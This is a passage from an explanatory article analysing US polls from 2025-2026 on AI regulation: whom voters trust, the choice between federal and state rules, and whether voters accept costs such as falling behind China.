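| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom to trust on one model's safety | 30% | 14% | 56% not familiar enough |
| Vigers and Lall | Who writes the rules | 54% | 53% jointly, 16% each for itself | |
| Balara, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | 51% federal, 39% state | 54% | |
| Vigers and Lall | Who tests AI systems | 48% | 37% | 72% independent experts |
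| Fox News, June 2026 | Which is the greater threat | 47% | 52% | |

Voters clearly prefer the government to AI companies when they must choose one to make the decision, but they give the two about equal roles when they can involve both. It is therefore roughly right that voters trust the government more on safety decisions, but mostly because they trust the companies so little.

### Independent experts, courts and the states

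Independent experts do better than officials or executives when polls include them as an option. Scientists also came first in the Cicero Institute's poll, although it asked who should develop AI, not who should oversee it. Voters who distrust both officials and executives can choose experts instead.

In practice, it is harder to avoid choosing between companies and the government, because somebody has to select the experts, pay them and act on what they find. If the company does all three, the experts may be lenient to keep its business. If a law requires the tests, voters have to rely on Congress to write it and an agency to enforce it. The 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported *requiring* companies to meet independent standards, so many people who have little confidence in the government were probably asking it to act.

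On September 29, Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)). Quinnipiac had finished its interviews two days before the announcement, so its respondents could not have judged the agreement. The AI Policy Institute had offered likely voters a similar choice in June, and they preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. The institute favours regulation, but the choice it offered was not obviously unfair to the voluntary option.

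Courts were not among the answers in the Fox poll on who should oversee AI, although they already provide some oversight. People whom an AI system has harmed can sue, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful without any new agency. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, so they would be little use against the kind of catastrophe that worries 73% of adults. A voter who prefers lawsuits to regulators had to pick another answer, perhaps "no regulation".

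Many people seem to want national AI rules and regard state laws as a stopgap. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead on AI. But in the Morning Consult poll, 57% thought states should be able to pass their own AI laws, and only 24% would prohibit this to spare companies a patchwork of rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half of likely voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI.

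The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes barring state AI laws, tried to word a survey on the subject as neutrally as possible. Several respondents still complained that it was biased in favour of the industry (Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence*). A few comments can't show what most people thought, but they suggest that a balanced question may seem slanted to an angry respondent.

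### Costs and competition with China

Opponents of regulation argue that rules would slow American companies and let China overtake them. Pollsters have tested this argument in several ways, and support for rules has mostly persisted.

In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The 80% is close to Quinnipiac's 86%. But slower development is a weak test of what people would give up for safety. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, as 64% did in the AP-NORC poll, would count a delay as a benefit. Neither question mentioned a personal drawback, such as higher prices or a long wait for a new medical tool.

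Losing the lead to China is a better test because 79% of Americans in the Gallup survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Change Research had found a similar majority in March 2025, when it asked about rules that might make American companies less competitive.

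Fox News also asked voters to choose between the two aims. In its December poll, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Other polls asked about the two separately, which is less informative. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal notes that these answers do not show how people rank AI safety against competition with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll with the same limitation, conducted for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens. Guardrails were more popular in that poll, but it doesn't show what people would choose if they couldn't have both.

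Even the explicit trade-offs are hypothetical. Respondents had to imagine what losing the lead would mean, and some may not have believed that regulation would cause it. If China released a far more capable model next year, respondents could answer the same question quite differently.

### Why distrust could lead to regulation anyway

Voters who distrust companies may support regulation even if they don't trust the government more. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that countries where people trust each other and their institutions less tend to have more regulation. In the paper's model, distrust makes people demand regulation, and heavy regulation then discourages them from becoming trustworthy, so a country can get stuck with low trust and heavy regulation. The model implies that people in low-trust countries want more government intervention even though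 they know their government is corrupt.

A voter with a low opinion of government inspectors can still reasonably want them to check AI models, as an invented example shows. Suppose the voter believes that, of every 100 powerful models, 10 would do serious harm if companies alone judged their safety. The voter expects inspectors to miss 7 of those 10 and to block 20 of the 90 safe models by mistake. Inspection would then prevent three disasters but block 20 useful products. If a disaster is 50 times as bad as losing a useful product, preventing three is worth losing up to 150 products, so the voter should support inspection. If a disaster is only 5 times as bad, preventing three is worth losing no more than 15, so the voter should oppose it.

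The voter has the same opinion of the inspectors in both cases, but the answer changes with how bad they think a dangerous model would be. A voter can support a government check without trusting the government more than the companies, as long as they think the check would prevent more harm than it causes. They would still need that greater trust in the government to support giving it the whole decision.

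Many American voters seem to want the federal government to address AI regulation urgently, even though they doubt its ability to regulate AI. In a January Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence in that ability. In a May Fox News poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. If neither opinion changed much in between, at least 40% of registered voters held both (63 + 77 − 100).

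A study of individuals supports the idea that fear of AI matters more than trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,098 Americans in 2023. On its own, trust in the government went with less support for slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because people who trusted the government usually trusted AI companies and products too. Among people with similar trust in AI companies and products, more trust in the government went with slightly more support. Once the analysis also accounted for perceived risk, the effect on support was 0.08 for trust in the government, −0.10 for trust in companies and 0.51 for perceived risk, on a common scale where 1 is a typical difference between two people's answers.

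A later experiment further weakens the case that trust plays a role. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Trust in technology firms and trust in government had no significant association with agreement that AI requires regulation, while people who saw AI as risky agreed more strongly. The two studies differ partly because people can favour regulating AI without wanting to slow or ban it. Neither study shows whether trust affects these views, because the researchers could only measure trust, not change it.

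Lundgren and Tallberg tested preferences about the design of the rules more rigorously. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, which varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms would write them, and whether they were national or international. Because these features were assigned at random, any difference in how often people chose proposals with a given feature must come from that feature or from chance. Across all countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They chose proposals by governments only about 3 points more often than proposals by firms, and had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. Americans preferred government overall, but their preference for putting safety first was stronger.

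### How firm these opinions are

Few voters have thought about how an AI regulator would work, so their answers may depend heavily on the information in a questionnaire. Their answers also depend on the alternative offered, as they did in Navigator's questions about data centers. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of likely voters preferred a ban to a local data center with no AI-specific rules, but 38% preferred a ban to a data center with mandatory safeguards.

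Information can also change opinions within a few minutes. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about AI's effect on the environment, and those people became less supportive of regulation. An industry with a large advertising budget could try this on a larger scale. Daron Shaw, one of the two pollsters who run the Fox News surveys, calls attitudes to AI regulation "fluid". Bores apparently sees an opportunity in this, saying of the debate: "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs" (Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*).

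The polls are an even weaker guide because AI is a low priority for voters. It came last of the 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation, so a politician who ignored the majority for regulation might not have lost many votes. Many of that majority may also have no particular rules in mind. In the Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but Gallup did not ask which ones, so the 97% could include both people who want labels on AI-made images and people who want to close the laboratories.

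Polls have consistently found majority support for federal oversight of AI. The AI Policy Institute asked about it in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Fox News, Gallup and Quinnipiac, which do not campaign for regulation, also found majorities. Opinions made up on the spot, which people sometimes give when asked about fictitious issues, would be unlikely to lean the same way in so many polls with different wording.

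The polls are least useful for predicting support for a particular law. A bill has to name an agency, set penalties and specify who pays for the tests, and opponents can attack each of those choices. The 86% who support independent standards have not yet heard those attacks, and many may not know which agency they would trust to enforce the standards.
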